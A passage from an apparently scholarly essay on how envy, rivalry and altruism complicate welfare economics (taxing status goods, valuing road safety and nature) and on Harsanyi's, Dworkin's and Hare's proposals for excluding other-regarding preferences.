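Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, invented a good with no use. At the University of Essex, 224 people earned tokens worth 50 pence each by dragging sliders across a screen. They could spend the tokens on digital "decals" of the laboratory's logo, which disappeared at the end of each round. The four members of each group then saw how many decals the others had bought. A selfish player had no reason to buy any, and in a typical round of the first ten, about two thirds of players bought none. The share of buyers roughly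 doubled when players learned they could revise their purchases after seeing everyone else's.

Among players who bought some decals but did not spend everything, purchases rose roughly one for one with the average in the rest of the group, and fell when the others' purchases were more spread out. In the model that best matched this pattern, out of seven, players compare themselves with each of the others, envy is stronger than pride, and each further increase in a gap matters less. Freer and colleagues assumed that envy was stronger rather than estimating it. They rejected a model in which players care only about rank, because only about a third of buyers spent the minimum needed to rank above the next person down. Rank may predict how people feel about their incomes better than it predicts how they spend.

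The decal purchases do not prove that as many people would pay for status outside a laboratory. Buying jumped as soon as the new rounds began, before anyone had revised anything, so novelty may explain part of the increase. Players also could do little with their tokens besides buy decals or keep them.

### A race between two people

Suppose Alice and Bob each have 10 units to divide between a visible good, such as a car, and a private good that nobody else sees. Let v be the amount Alice spends on the visible good and h the amount she spends on the private one. Her utility is

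ln h + ln v + r × (ln v − ln of Bob's v)

and Bob's is the same with the names exchanged. The number r measures rivalry.

If r is zero, the two goods are equally important to Alice, so she spends 5 on each. If r is 1, the visible good counts twice for her, once for its own sake and once for her position, so she spends two thirds of her money on it (6.67) and the rest (3.33) on the private good. Bob does the same, so neither is ahead. The table shows Alice's utility when she and Bob are both rivalrous.

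| | Bob spends 5 on v | Bob spends 6.67 on v |
|---|---|---|
| Alice spends 5 on v | 3.22 | 2.93 |
| Alice spends 6.67 on v | 3.39 | 3.10 |

Alice gains 0.17 in utility by spending 6.67 instead of 5, whatever Bob does. But if both spend 6.67, each has a utility of 3.10, compared with 3.22 if both spend 5. This is as bad for each of them as losing 0.57 of the original 10 units.

A planner who adds up Alice's and Bob's utilities would have each of them spend 5. The two rivalry terms cancel in the sum because Alice's lead is exactly Bob's shortfall. A planner who thinks rivalry deserves no weight would therefore reach the same answer, so in this case nobody has to decide whether envy should count.

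The cancelling depends on Alice and Bob being equally rivalrous. If Alice has an r of 1 and Bob has none, each addition to Bob's car lowers Alice's utility by exactly as much as it raises his. The first planner would then have him spend almost nothing on it, while the second would still give him 5.

The planners also disagree when one person has more money and envy hurts more than pride pleases. Suppose Alice has 12 units and Bob has 8, and the planners cannot move money between them. Let the weight on the comparison be 1 for whoever is behind and 0.5 for whoever is ahead. Bob then loses twice as much from any gap as Alice gains, so the gap lowers the total.

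| | Alice's v (out of 12) | Bob's v (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Left to themselves | 7.20 | 5.33 |
| Planner who ignores rivalry | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Planner who counts rivalry | 4.63 | 4.63 |

The planner who counts rivalry gives Alice and Bob identical cars, although Alice is 50% richer. Alice therefore has to buy a smaller car than she would want for its own sake, and Bob a larger one. Apart from how they feel about each other's cars, both are slightly worse off than under the other planner. Bob still prefers this arrangement because he doesn't have to see a better car next door.

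If incomes were equal, the planners would again agree, since neither wants a gap. How much they disagree in practice therefore depends on how unequal incomes are and on how much stronger envy is than pride. The evidence from California and the 109 countries leaves the relative strength of envy and pride uncertain.

### Taxing, hiding or disregarding

Frank proposes to remedy these races with a tax modelled on the charges that some governments impose on polluters. In the first example, a 100 per cent tax on the visible good would end the race if the government returned the revenue in equal shares. Alice and Bob would each get 5 units back, giving them 15 each to spend. Each would spend 10 on the visible good, half of it tax, and 5 on the private one. They would each have 5 units of each good, as if they felt no rivalry. In this model the right tax rate always equals r.

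In *Paternalism against Veblen*, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2018) show that even a government that disregards envy often would not oppose such a tax. They compare a government that respects people's wish to be ahead with one that does not, and find that the two often follow very similar rules for income tax. The formulas are identical if everyone compares themselves with the average and cares equally about position, and the government can tax without the usual practical constraints.

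The example of the two cars shows why. The government that respects rivalry taxes Alice's car because it makes Bob feel worse, while the government that disregards rivalry taxes it because she is paying for being ahead of Bob, which that government does not count as a benefit. When Alice and Bob are equally rivalrous, the harm to Bob equals the benefit to Alice that the second government leaves out.

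Deciding what to tax is harder. *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005) found that people care about their relative position even in vacations and insurance, and also about the absolute quality of their cars and houses. A tax on luxury cars would therefore leave some rivalry untaxed and penalise some people who buy them because they like driving. A tax on income or total spending avoids having to choose which goods to tax, but also falls on a nurse who works extra shifts to pay for a visit to her mother. Critiques such as *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argue that advocates of much more progressive taxes have not made their case. The experiments are evidence that rivalry exists, but they do not give the value of r needed to set a tax rate.

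Governments and employers can also hide the information people need to compare incomes. When Card and colleagues wrote, about a third of American companies had contracts forbidding employees to discuss their pay. Their study found that disclosure upset the low-paid without pleasing anyone else, which suggests why employers might want such contracts. But secrecy may be bad for employees even if it keeps them content. A woman who discovers that she is underpaid will be unhappy for a while, but she may then find a better job. Some economists argue that employers keep pay secret to stop people leaving.

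The Nordic countries had a similar dispute about tax records. According to Perez-Truglia, supporters of publication said it could deter corrupt politicians and tax evaders, while opponents said people would use it to snoop on their friends. Both sides had a point. Erlend Bø and colleagues (2015) found that Norwegian business owners reported about 3 per cent more income in places where the websites increased access the most. Perez-Truglia argues that governments can disclose information in many ways, and the 2014 rule kept the records open while stopping most casual searches.

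Secrecy about income may also encourage people to show off. If Bob cannot look up Alice's salary, her car is one of his few clues to it, so she has another reason to buy a better one. Freer and colleagues cite evidence that Black and Hispanic households in the United States spend more on visible goods than similar white households, which is consistent with people signalling their income when others cannot easily see it. Hiding incomes might therefore reduce comparisons of salaries but lead people to spend more on the possessions others judge them by.

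### What Alice's spending reveals

A machine that learns from purchases faces the same difficulty as the tax authority, because it needs to know how much of Alice's spending is rivalry. Suppose it allows for the possibility that she likes the visible good more than the private one, and gives the visible good a weight of a in her utility in place of 1:

ln h + a × ln v + r × (ln v − ln of Bob's v)

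Alice now divides her spending between the visible good and the private one in the ratio a + r to 1. If she spends 6.67 on the visible good and 3.33 on the private one, the machine can infer only that a + r is 2. That is consistent with the rivalrous Alice of the example, for whom a and r are both 1, and equally with a woman who has a = 2 and no rivalry, and who loves cars for their own sake.

A machine that assumes people care only about their own consumption will choose the second description, and so estimate that Alice values the car for itself twice as much as she does. If it furnished a house for her on an island with no neighbours, it would spend 6.67 on visible things when she would want 5. If it planned for both Alice and Bob, it would calculate that each should ideally spend 6.67, although both would prefer that they each spent 5. A machine that shopped only for Alice would be right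 to spend 6.67, because she wants that whatever Bob does, and the same is true of a machine that shopped only for Bob.

Watching how Alice responds to Bob does not help in this model, because her best choice is the same however much he spends. The decal buyers did respond to one another, so real behaviour may be more informative. But if Alice buys a new car soon after Bob does, she may only have learned from him that it is a good one. The decals avoided this confusion because everyone knew they were useless. An observer who did not know this and saw people buying them would have concluded that people at Essex liked the laboratory's logo.

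Changing who can see the purchase would be a better test. Freer and colleagues mention a field experiment in which people wanted a platinum credit card even though it had no better practical benefits than an alternative, and used it mainly where others could see it. But hiding Alice's purchases from Bob removes only her wish to impress him. In half of the Essex sessions, players saw what the others had bought but not who had bought it, so they had little chance to impress anyone. They spent somewhat less on average, though the difference could be due to chance, and many still bought. To learn why Alice wants the car, the machine would have to observe her when neither she nor Bob knows what the other drives.

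The machine could not use private goods as a neutral standard, since people compare vacations and insurance too. Suppose Alice is as rivalrous about the private good as about the visible one, because Bob tells her about his holidays. Each good then has a weight of 2 in her utility, and she spends 5 on each. The machine would correctly infer that she likes the two equally, but nothing she bought would reveal her rivalry.

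## Pricing road safety when people care about each other

Affection makes it hard for a government to decide how much to spend on road safety, much as rivalry makes it hard to set the right tax on cars. Officials usually value a safety measure by what people would pay for it, and most people would pay something for the safety of others as well as their own. Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether officials should add the two amounts together.

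Bergstrom's *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2004) describes a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina. On average, people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a particular hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone, and about six times as much to reduce it for everyone in the United States. The country had roughly forty times as many people as the state, so the answers can't reflect equal concern for each person. But even if respondents exaggerated, adding what they would pay for others could multiply the measured benefit several times over.

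### Two people and a crash barrier

Suppose a crash barrier is worth 50 dollars to Alice for her own safety and 50 to Bob for his, and each would have to pay 60 in tax for it. If they were indifferent to each other, both would turn it down. Now suppose each has a caring factor of 0.5. Alice would pay another 25 to protect Bob, and he would pay another 25 to protect her. An official who adds up all four amounts gets 150, which is more than the total cost of 120, and builds the barrier.

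If Alice cares about Bob's whole well-being, however, she minds his tax bill as well as valuing his safety. The barrier changes his well-being by 50 − 60, or −10, and hers by the same amount, so her utility changes by

−10 + 0.5 × (−10) = −15

and so does his. The official counted Bob's safety twice, once through him and once through Alice, but counted his bill only once. Treating the bills in the same way as the benefits gives 150 against 180. When two people care about each other's whole well-being equally, their affection multiplies both sides by 1 + C and can't change which is larger.

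Alice may instead care about Bob's safety but not his finances. Her utility then leaves out his payment and changes by −10 + 0.5 × 50, or 15. If Bob feels the same way about her, both want the barrier and the official's total of 150 is correct. Each still pays 60 for protection worth 50 to them, so a planner who counted only well-being would refuse to build the barrier, although the Pareto condition requires it.

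There are also cases in between. Let s be the weight each gives to the other's safety and m the weight each gives to the other's money. If they split the cost equally, both gain as long as each pays less than

50 × (1 + s) / (1 + m)

| What each cares about in the other | s | m | Change in each person's utility at 60 each | Highest worthwhile price each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −10 | 50 |
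| Whole well-being | 0.5 | 0.5 | −15 | 50 |
| Safety more than money | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 60 |
| Safety only | 0.5 | 0 | +15 | 75 |
| Money only | 0 | 0.5 | −40 | 33 |

In three of these rows, Alice would pay the same 25 dollars to protect Bob, but the barrier leaves them worse off in one, better off in another and equally well off in the third. In the last row, even a barrier costing 40 dollars each, which two selfish people would happily buy, makes both worse off. Long's *Estimating an Altruism-Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life* similarly concludes that official figures are too low if altruists focus on other people's safety and too high if they focus on other people's wealth.

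### The general result and its conditions

According to Andersson and Lindberg, Bergstrom showed in 1982 that if people are pure altruists, who care about others' well-being and respect their preferences, the right value of safety is the same as if everyone were selfish. Several economists in the 1970s, including Michael Jones-Lee, had thought officials should raise the value to reflect altruism. Jones-Lee identified the exception in *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety* (1991). Within a utilitarian framework, officials should count payments for others' safety in full if and only if people care about others' safety and about nothing else that affects others' utility.

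*Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life* (Jones-Lee, 1992) extended the analysis to other kinds and degrees of concern. Andersson and Lindberg report that Bergstrom's result also holds for one kind of paternalist, so overriding someone's preferences is not enough to justify a higher figure. In the example, altruism raises the price worth paying only if people give more weight to each other's safety than to each other's money.

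In a later paper, Bergstrom asks when a measure could make everyone better off if the government shared out the cost in the right way. If the amounts people would pay for their own benefit add up to more than the cost, the government can cover it by charging each person a little less than she would pay, so everyone's own life improves. Pure altruists welcome one another's gains, so their utilities rise too.

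This proof assumes that nobody puts a negative weight on anyone else's well-being. Suppose the barrier costs only 80, and Alice pays 45 while Bob pays 35. Her well-being rises by 5 and his by 15. But if Alice is rivalrous, as in Russell's model, with a weight of 1.5 on her own well-being and −0.5 on Bob's, her utility doesn't change. It would rise if they split the cost equally.

The test can also reject a measure that everyone would accept. For example, a barrier might cost $60 and protect only Bob, who is poor and values it at $50. Alice is rich and would gladly give up a dollar whenever Bob gains at least 80 cents. She would pay for the whole barrier, though both would be happier if she gave him the $60 instead. To exclude such cases, Bergstrom starts from a situation in which there is no transfer of money alone that everyone would welcome.

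From that starting point, and with some standard assumptions about preferences and costs, he proves that no increase in safety can benefit everyone if the next small increase costs more than it is worth to the people it protects. Suppose another metre of barrier fails this test. Removing a short stretch would then save enough money to compensate everybody for the lost protection. If lengthening the barrier could also please everybody, then so could some mixture of the two plans, because the assumed preferences favour a blend of two improvements. But one such mixture leaves the barrier at its current length and only moves money around, which by assumption cannot please everyone. Officials can use the result to decide which direction to go in, but it doesn't settle every large project, since a big change can fail the test on private values and still be acceptable to everyone.

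### Milgrom's objection and the price of nature

The same issue arose in a dispute about pricing environmental damage. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, researchers surveyed Americans to estimate the loss to people who might never go there. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, explains that someone may be willing to give up money to protect a wilderness that she, and perhaps everyone else, will never visit. Market purchases generally don't reveal this "existence value", so researchers ask people what they would pay, a method called contingent valuation.

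The economist Paul Milgrom objected that the totals could include the same benefit more than once. If Alice would pay for a clean beach partly because Bob swims there, the total counts his enjoyment twice, once through his answer and once through hers. In *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993), Milgrom argued that analysts should add up only private valuations. Bergstrom says several environmental economists who discussed the paper with him found this hard to accept. Michael Hanemann, who defended the surveys in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation* (1994), replied that a value based on altruism is as legitimate as any other.

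Hanemann's principle is reasonable, but it doesn't make the total correct if people are pure altruists. An analyst can accept that Alice's sympathy for Bob matters and still find that it makes no difference once Alice considers Bob's share of the bill. (Ronald Dworkin's separate objection to double counting is about whether the procedure treats people as equals.) But Milgrom's rule is too strict for people who care about only one part of others' lives. There is also no double counting if Alice values whooping cranes for their own sake, because her answer isn't based on another person's benefit.

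It is hard to tell from a survey which of these motives a respondent has. Bergstrom discusses a typical question about the most a household would pay for a programme to increase the whooping crane population by 10 per cent. A respondent might take this to mean what she would pay if the cranes depended on her alone, or the largest tax she would accept for herself and everyone like her. Bergstrom argues that cost-benefit analysis needs the answer to the second question, and that strong altruists will give a much larger figure if they answer the first. When Stevens and colleagues asked people why they would pay to restore animal populations, about 40 per cent said they wanted to do their fair share. Others wanted the pleasure of having contributed, a form of warm glow. Bishop (2018) notes that economists still disagree about whether to count this pleasure.

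An altruist's vote can still misstate how much she values a good for her own sake when a survey specifies a bill that everyone must pay. Johansson and Kriström (2021), in *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments*, give an example of a pure altruist who would pay 198 for an environmental improvement for her own sake. A survey asks her to vote on a plan that charges her and one other person the same amount. If the other person values the improvement at 394, she will vote for any charge up to about 264, because he gains more than he pays and she cares about his gain. If he cares more about money and less about the improvement, she may refuse anything above 159. Her vote can therefore overstate her own value by a third or understate it by a fifth.

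In theory, the remedy is to tell her that everybody will pay exactly what the improvement is worth to them. Nobody else would then gain or lose, so she need only consider her own benefit. But asking her an open-ended question about the most she would pay gives her a reason to exaggerate or understate to influence the result, whereas a yes-or-no vote can avoid this. Johansson and Kriström call the choice between the two formats a catch-22. They add that neither the expert panel that reviewed contingent valuation for the US government in 1993 nor a widely used set of recommendations from 2017 addresses the problem.

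Bergstrom suggests asking people to ignore any benefit to others. This is easier with road safety than with cranes. Jones-Lee and colleagues asked British adults what they would pay for a device that protected only the driver of their car, and then for one that protected the passengers too. The first answer gives the private value, but if people care about their passengers' safety and not the rest of their welfare, officials who use that value alone will spend too little on safety.

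### Which kind of altruism people have

Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007), in *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, let people give money or nicotine patches to a smoker with diabetes. The patient wanted patches, but not enough to pay the market price. A pure altruist would therefore prefer to send cash. Yet average donations were 40 per cent larger among people who could give patches than among those who could give money. When donors could choose, more than 90 per cent of donations were patches. The pattern held in further experiments, including one that replaced money with food stamps and one that replaced patches with exercise.

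This is good evidence against pure altruism, at least where health is concerned, but weaker evidence that people care about health alone. Donors who could give only cash still gave some, so they may have put some weight on the patient's money, although warm glow could also explain it. A smoker is also an unusual recipient, since donors may have feared that he would spend cash on cigarettes. And because the patient never had to pay for anything, the experiment does not show how much donors would have minded billing him. That weight is m in the table, and the decision about the barrier depends on it. I think the evidence puts most people between the second and fourth rows, which leaves a wide range of prices.

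Governments mostly leave altruism out when they value safety measures. They use a figure called the value of a statistical life. If each of 100,000 people would pay 107 dollars to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay 10.7 million dollars to prevent one death on average. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) recommends this figure, in 2022 prices, as the default for its analysts. It comes from 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, all but five of which use labour market data, such as the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. A roofer's wage may show what he will accept for risking his own life, but not what he would pay to protect a stranger. *Self-protection, altruism and the value of statistical life* (Dickie, 2018) notes that agencies in Canada, the European Union and Britain also routinely use a value based on people's own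 wealth and their own safety.

The EPA tells analysts to consider "values arising from altruism" when they test how much their results depend on their assumptions. Its advice on valuing deaths includes no figure for altruism and does not distinguish between concern for others' safety and concern for their general well-being. An analyst who followed it by adding what people would pay for others could repeat the mistake with the crash barrier. The article *The Value of Human Life* criticises agencies for the opposite mistake of ignoring people who care specifically about others' safety. The nicotine patch experiment gives this criticism some support but doesn't show how much officials should add for altruism.

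### The case for counting social preferences

Some economists object to leaving other-regarding preferences out of welfare economics. Manski quotes Marc Fleurbaey's explanation that economists usually exclude them because the allocation of resources should not depend on who attracts benevolent or malevolent feelings. He contrasts this with the view of Fehr and Charness, who think it makes little sense to design policy as if people cared only about their own consumption when experiments show otherwise. They ask whether economics isn't built on respect for people's preferences. Manski agrees with them, and proposes measures of social welfare in which each person's utility includes her views about equity.

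Bergstrom's result conflicts with this less than it may seem to. He assumes that people care about one another, and shows that private values are enough to tell whether some way of sharing the cost could benefit everyone. They don't determine who should pay. If the tax for the barrier falls mainly on the poor, Alice's dislike of inequality is a reason for her to oppose it, even if another way of sharing the cost could benefit everyone. Governments also can't always transfer money as freely as the theory assumes, so a barrier in Bob's street may be worth building if nobody is going to give him the cash instead.

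In *Citizen Preferences and BCA*, Beeson instead asks what people would pay for safety behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know which member of society they will be. They have to consider everyone's safety and everyone's bill, because they might turn out to be anyone.

Manski acknowledges that his general approach, which respects all preferences, also allows for less attractive ones, such as wanting more inequality or favouring discrimination against certain groups. He analyses only preferences for equity, so he does not have to decide what weight the others deserve.

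### What Robbie would need to observe

Suppose Robbie learns that Alice would pay up to 25 dollars to give Bob an airbag that he values at 50 dollars, and infers a caring factor of 0.5. Alice would make this choice whether she cares about Bob's whole well-being or only about his safety. Watching her buy him better brakes and a helmet would make Robbie more confident in the caring factor, but it still couldn't tell whether to vote for the barrier on her behalf.

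Bob's parking fines would be more informative. The first Alice would pay up to 30 dollars to spare him a 60-dollar fine, and the second would pay nothing. Russell's formula can describe only the first, because it has a single weight for everything that makes Bob's life go well. To describe the second, Robbie would need separate weights for Bob's safety and money, and perhaps for his health, education and other parts of his life that she cares about to different degrees.

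The two Alices also want different things when Bob disagrees with them. If someone offers Bob 60 dollars for the airbag, he would be better off selling it. A robot acting for the first Alice should help him sell it, while one acting for the second should try to talk him out of it.

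## Harsanyi's and Dworkin's proposals to ignore some preferences

Cost-benefit analysts mostly leave altruism out of their figures by habit or for practical reasons. John Harsanyi and Ronald Dworkin argued that a society should ignore some preferences on principle, even if it could measure them perfectly. Harsanyi at first excluded only hostile preferences, while Dworkin excluded every preference about what other people should have.

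### Harsanyi and the sadist

Harsanyi's essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977, reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982) defends preference utilitarianism, the view that a society should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible overall. Harsanyi starts from a principle he calls preference autonomy, which holds that a person's own wants are the only final test of what is good or bad for them.

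Harsanyi counts only a person's true preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in a suitable state of mind. Her manifest preferences are the ones her behaviour shows, and they may come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he later gave the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than medicine A. Ron would prefer A if he knew the medical facts, so a doctor who gives him A is still following his preferences.

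People can still be malicious when they are better informed, so Harsanyi adds a second step, which excludes "clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" even when they are true preferences. He argues, in a passage Russell borrowed, that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of general goodwill and human sympathy, which can't oblige them to help one person hurt another out of ill will. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality", so his wish for food counts as much as anyone's but his hostile feelings don't count.

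Goodwill towards some people often justifies a policy that hurts others. A new road may ruin the view from Bob's house, and a utilitarian will still build it if enough drivers benefit. So it must be the drivers' motive that matters to Harsanyi. They would be just as happy with a road that spared the view, whereas only harm satisfies the sadist. This reasoning is persuasive for sadism and malice but less so for envy, because an envious Alice might be as content to catch up with Bob as to see him lose what he has.

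Harsanyi acknowledged that another utilitarian, J. J. C. Smart, took the opposite view. He also credited the German philosopher Leonard Nelson with an earlier distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, but complained that Nelson gave no clear criterion for telling them apart. Harsanyi did not give one either, leaving the problem for another occasion.

Harsanyi returned to malevolent preferences in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988). Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, reports that by 1995 Harsanyi had widened the exclusion to all preferences about what others should get, even altruistic ones. Harsanyi still thought altruism was real. In 1992 he had insisted that parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness, not their own. Ng supposes that Harsanyi wanted to avoid counting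 the same person's well-being more than once.

### Two law school cases

Dworkin had proposed the wider exclusion almost twenty years earlier, after comparing two men whom law schools had rejected. He published the argument in *The New York Review of Books* in February 1976 and again in *Taking Rights Seriously* the following year.

Heman Sweatt, who was black, applied to the University of Texas Law School in 1945. The school refused him because state law allowed it to admit only whites. In *Sweatt v. Painter*, the Supreme Court held that this violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees everyone equal protection of the laws. Marco DeFunis, who was Jewish, applied to the University of Washington's law school in 1970. The school screened most applicants by an average predicted from their college grades and test scores, but a special committee considered applicants from certain minorities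 without this screening. The school rejected DeFunis and conceded that it would have accepted a minority applicant with his average. After a lower court ruled in his favour, the school admitted him. By the time *DeFunis v. Odegaard* reached the Supreme Court, the school had promised to let him graduate, so the justices dismissed the case without deciding it.

Many lawyers thought the two cases had to be decided the same way, because both schools classified applicants by race. Dworkin thought Texas had wronged Sweatt but Washington had not wronged DeFunis. In his view, DeFunis had a right to "treatment as an equal", meaning the school had to show as much concern for his interests as for anyone else's, but he had no right to a place. A parent with two sick children, one of them dying, does not show equal concern by tossing a coin for the last dose of medicine. Similarly, a law school can take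 DeFunis's interests seriously and still reject him if its policy does enough good. More black lawyers might, for example, improve legal services for black clients and reduce social tensions.

Texas could have defended itself in much the same way. Dworkin imagines an unprejudiced admissions committee reasoning that law firms had no use for black lawyers, because clients would not accept them, and that alumni would stop giving money to an integrated school. If most white Texans also wanted segregation, the sum of everyone's preferences might well have favoured it. Dworkin argues that this sum, even if correctly calculated, would have been unfair because of the kind of preferences it included.

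Dworkin would count personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, but not external ones. In an example from BLTC Research, your wish to be rich and mine should both count, but my wish that you be poor should not.

One of Dworkin's examples concerns scarce medicine. Suppose a hospital has one dose, worth 10 units to a black patient and 6 to a white one. If only personal preferences count, the black patient gets it. But if fifty healthy racists each have a preference worth 0.1 that the white patient should have it, the white patient's total rises to 11 and he gets the dose. The black patient then loses because of what other people think of him, although nobody needed the medicine more than he did.

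Affection can change the outcome in the same way. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Fifty people want to go to the theatre and 40 want to swim, all equally strongly. Another 20 don't swim but support the pool because they admire athletes, so the pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin calls this "a form of double counting", because the swimmers benefit both from their own preferences and from other people's wish that they get what they want.

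A utilitarian could try to count only personal preferences, but some preferences are hard to classify. A white student's wish for white classmates looks personal because it is about the company he keeps, but he may have it only because he despises black people. Dworkin would then call it parasitic on an external preference. He thinks no practical test can separate the two when prejudice is widespread, much as Robbie cannot separate Alice's envy from her affection. He therefore rejects the whole calculation, arguing that no utilitarian argument can fairly justify putting the victims of such prejudice at a disadvantage unless the same disadvantage would have been justified without the prejudice.

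Washington's policy passes this test. Some of the arguments for it rely on external preferences, such as some black clients' wish for a lawyer of their own race, but Dworkin thinks the other arguments may be strong enough on their own. He also describes what he calls an ideal argument, that a more equal society is better even if its citizens prefer inequality. This argument does not rely on preferences.

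Dworkin's objection does not cover every policy that harms people who face prejudice. If a government lets unemployment rise to control inflation, prejudiced employers will dismiss black workers first. Dworkin says that prejudice affects the consequences of this policy but plays no part in the argument for it. His rule therefore does not protect black workers here, even if they lose as much as they would under a policy designed to please racists.

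### Hart's objection and Dworkin's reply

In *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), which Nino (1992) reprinted in *Rights*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart disputed the charge of double counting. In the pool example, each of the 110 people has one preference, which is counted once. If the town ignored the preferences of the 20 people who admire athletes, those people would not be counted at all. Hart also denied that an outvoted minority has necessarily suffered contempt, since there may simply be more people on the other side. He thought that when a state stops people from living as they wish, the wrong lies in their loss of liberty, which would be no better if the state restricted everybody equally.

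Hart is right about the pool. A swimmer with many admirers has an advantage over one with none, but each admirer expresses a single preference of his own.

Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, defended his rule on grounds of consistency. Suppose many people believe that a woman named Sarah is special and her preferences should count twice. If a utilitarian official gives weight to their wish, Sarah may end up with as much as if he had adopted their theory. But as a utilitarian, he holds that everyone's preferences count equally, so he must think their theory is false. Dworkin argues that the official cannot reject the theory and then let preferences based on it decide the outcome. The same argument applies to a Nazi's wish that Jews' preferences count for less.

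This argument works better against racists than against people who admire athletes. The racists have a theory about whose needs matter, whereas the admirers like the idea of people swimming, which contradicts nothing in utilitarianism. Even counting a Nazi's preferences is not clearly inconsistent for a utilitarian. The Nazi thinks he should get his way because his theory is true, while the utilitarian official would let him have it only if enough people wanted it strongly enough. That is a terrible reason to give a Nazi his way, but the fault then lies in utilitarianism itself, not in applying it inconsistently.

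In an essay that Nino also reprints, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects preferences altogether as the basis for rights. Suppose a religious majority is very eager to spread its practices, while the minority cares only mildly about religion. Scanlon says these feelings are irrelevant to how much religious freedom the minority should have. Dworkin's rule would remove the majority's wish but leave the minority with only a weak preference, which a small inconvenience to others could outweigh. Scanlon would have officials judge the importance of an interest by a standard that does not depend on how strongly anyone feels.

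### A thousand spectators

R. M. Hare thought a utilitarian could count malicious preferences and still reach acceptable conclusions. According to the profile *Richard M Hare*, he rejected reliance on moral intuitions but wanted to keep the idea that moral judgements have something to do with preferences. In his theory, someone who judges an act right must be willing to prescribe it for all similar cases, whoever she might be in them. She must therefore imagine being each person the act affects, with that person's preferences, even if that person is a sadist. Her horror at the sadist's preferences is an intuition, so it doesn't justify ignoring them. Hare expected the victim's suffering to outweigh them in nearly all real cases.

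A counterexample is easy to invent. Suppose 1,000 spectators would each gain 1 unit from a cruel spectacle, its victim would lose 500, and five of the victim's friends would each lose 40.

| Rule | Spectators | Victim | Friends | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare: count every preference | +1,000 | −500 | −200 | +300 | Goes ahead |
| Harsanyi in 1977: exclude hostile preferences | 0 | −500 | −200 | −700 | Banned |
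| Dworkin, and Harsanyi by 1995: exclude all external preferences | 0 | −500 | 0 | −500 | Banned |

Under Hare's rule, any crowd of more than 700 is large enough. Under the other two, no crowd is.

Hare would compare the spectacle with harmless alternatives. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he suggests that chariot races or football would have excited Roman audiences as much as the arena did. The spectacle's net gain is only 300, so a harmless event would be better if it gave each spectator just over 0.3. Fear could also wipe out the gain if each spectator lost 0.3 from worrying about being the next victim. Hare also thought people should follow firm principles against cruelty in everyday life, because those who calculate case by case tend to make mistakes in their own favour.

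These are good reasons to expect that few real spectacles would pass Hare's test, but they all depend on facts that could be different. If nothing else would entertain this crowd and nobody was afraid, he would have to approve. Hare accepted such conclusions, arguing that our moral intuitions suit the actual world and are a poor guide to imaginary ones.

Harsanyi's two rules and Dworkin's agree about the cruel spectacle, but they can disagree about an innocent one when the victim has friends. Suppose 600 people would each gain 1 from a motor race in which one driver will lose 500. They want to see skilful driving and would prefer that nobody got hurt, so every rule counts their gains. Under Dworkin's rule, the total is +100 and the race goes ahead. Harsanyi's 1977 rule also counts the 200 that the driver's friends would lose, so the total is −100 and the race is stopped. Ignoring the friends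 seems callous, but if we count them, the race goes ahead when the driver has no friends and stops when he has five. His protection then depends on his popularity, which is what Dworkin wanted to prevent.

It is also doubtful that Dworkin's rule excludes the crowd at the cruel spectacle. The spectators want entertainment for themselves, which sounds like a personal preference. If they enjoy the show because they despise the victim, their preference depends on contempt, as the white student's does. But a crowd that would enjoy anybody's pain has no special contempt for this victim. If its preference counts as personal, the total is +500, even higher than Hare's, because the rule still leaves out the friends' preferences. Dworkin could forbid the spectacle by appealing to some other right, but excluding external preferences would not be enough.

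Sen and Williams also mention the possibility of giving external preferences less weight than personal ones. If the spectators and the friends each had a weight of 0.6, the total would be −20 and the spectacle would not take place. But discounting only means that a larger crowd is needed. Even with a weight of 0.1, the spectacle would go ahead if more than 5,200 people wanted to watch.

### Felt and unfelt concern

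A spectator's gain of 1 could be pleasure he feels or just the fulfilment of a wish. Ng argues that only felt effects should count. He uses "minding" for the felt kind, where a person becomes happier or less happy because of what happens to someone else. He uses "concerning" for the unfelt kind, where a person prefers something for another's sake, beyond any effect on their own happiness.

Economists had told Ng that unfelt concern for others could not exist, which is another statement of psychological egoism. His counterexample is a choice between two buttons. The first gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell, while the second gives you 999 trillion units and everyone else a very pleasant life. Even though you will forget the choice immediately, Ng expects most people to press the second button.

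Counting such concern gives extra weight to people whom others care about, as in Robbie's division of the ten units. In one of Ng's examples, it leads to a policy with 8 units of total well-being beating one with 9. Double counting is a fair objection here because Ng is adding up well-being, not votes.

Ng thinks grief is different. Suppose one of two people must die, and they are alike except that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who love her. Ng says most people would hope the second survives. Her relatives' suffering would be a harm on top of her death, so a planner who counts it is not counting the death twice. Ng objects that Dworkin's rule would ignore a mother's sorrow at losing her child, which could be worse for her than starvation.

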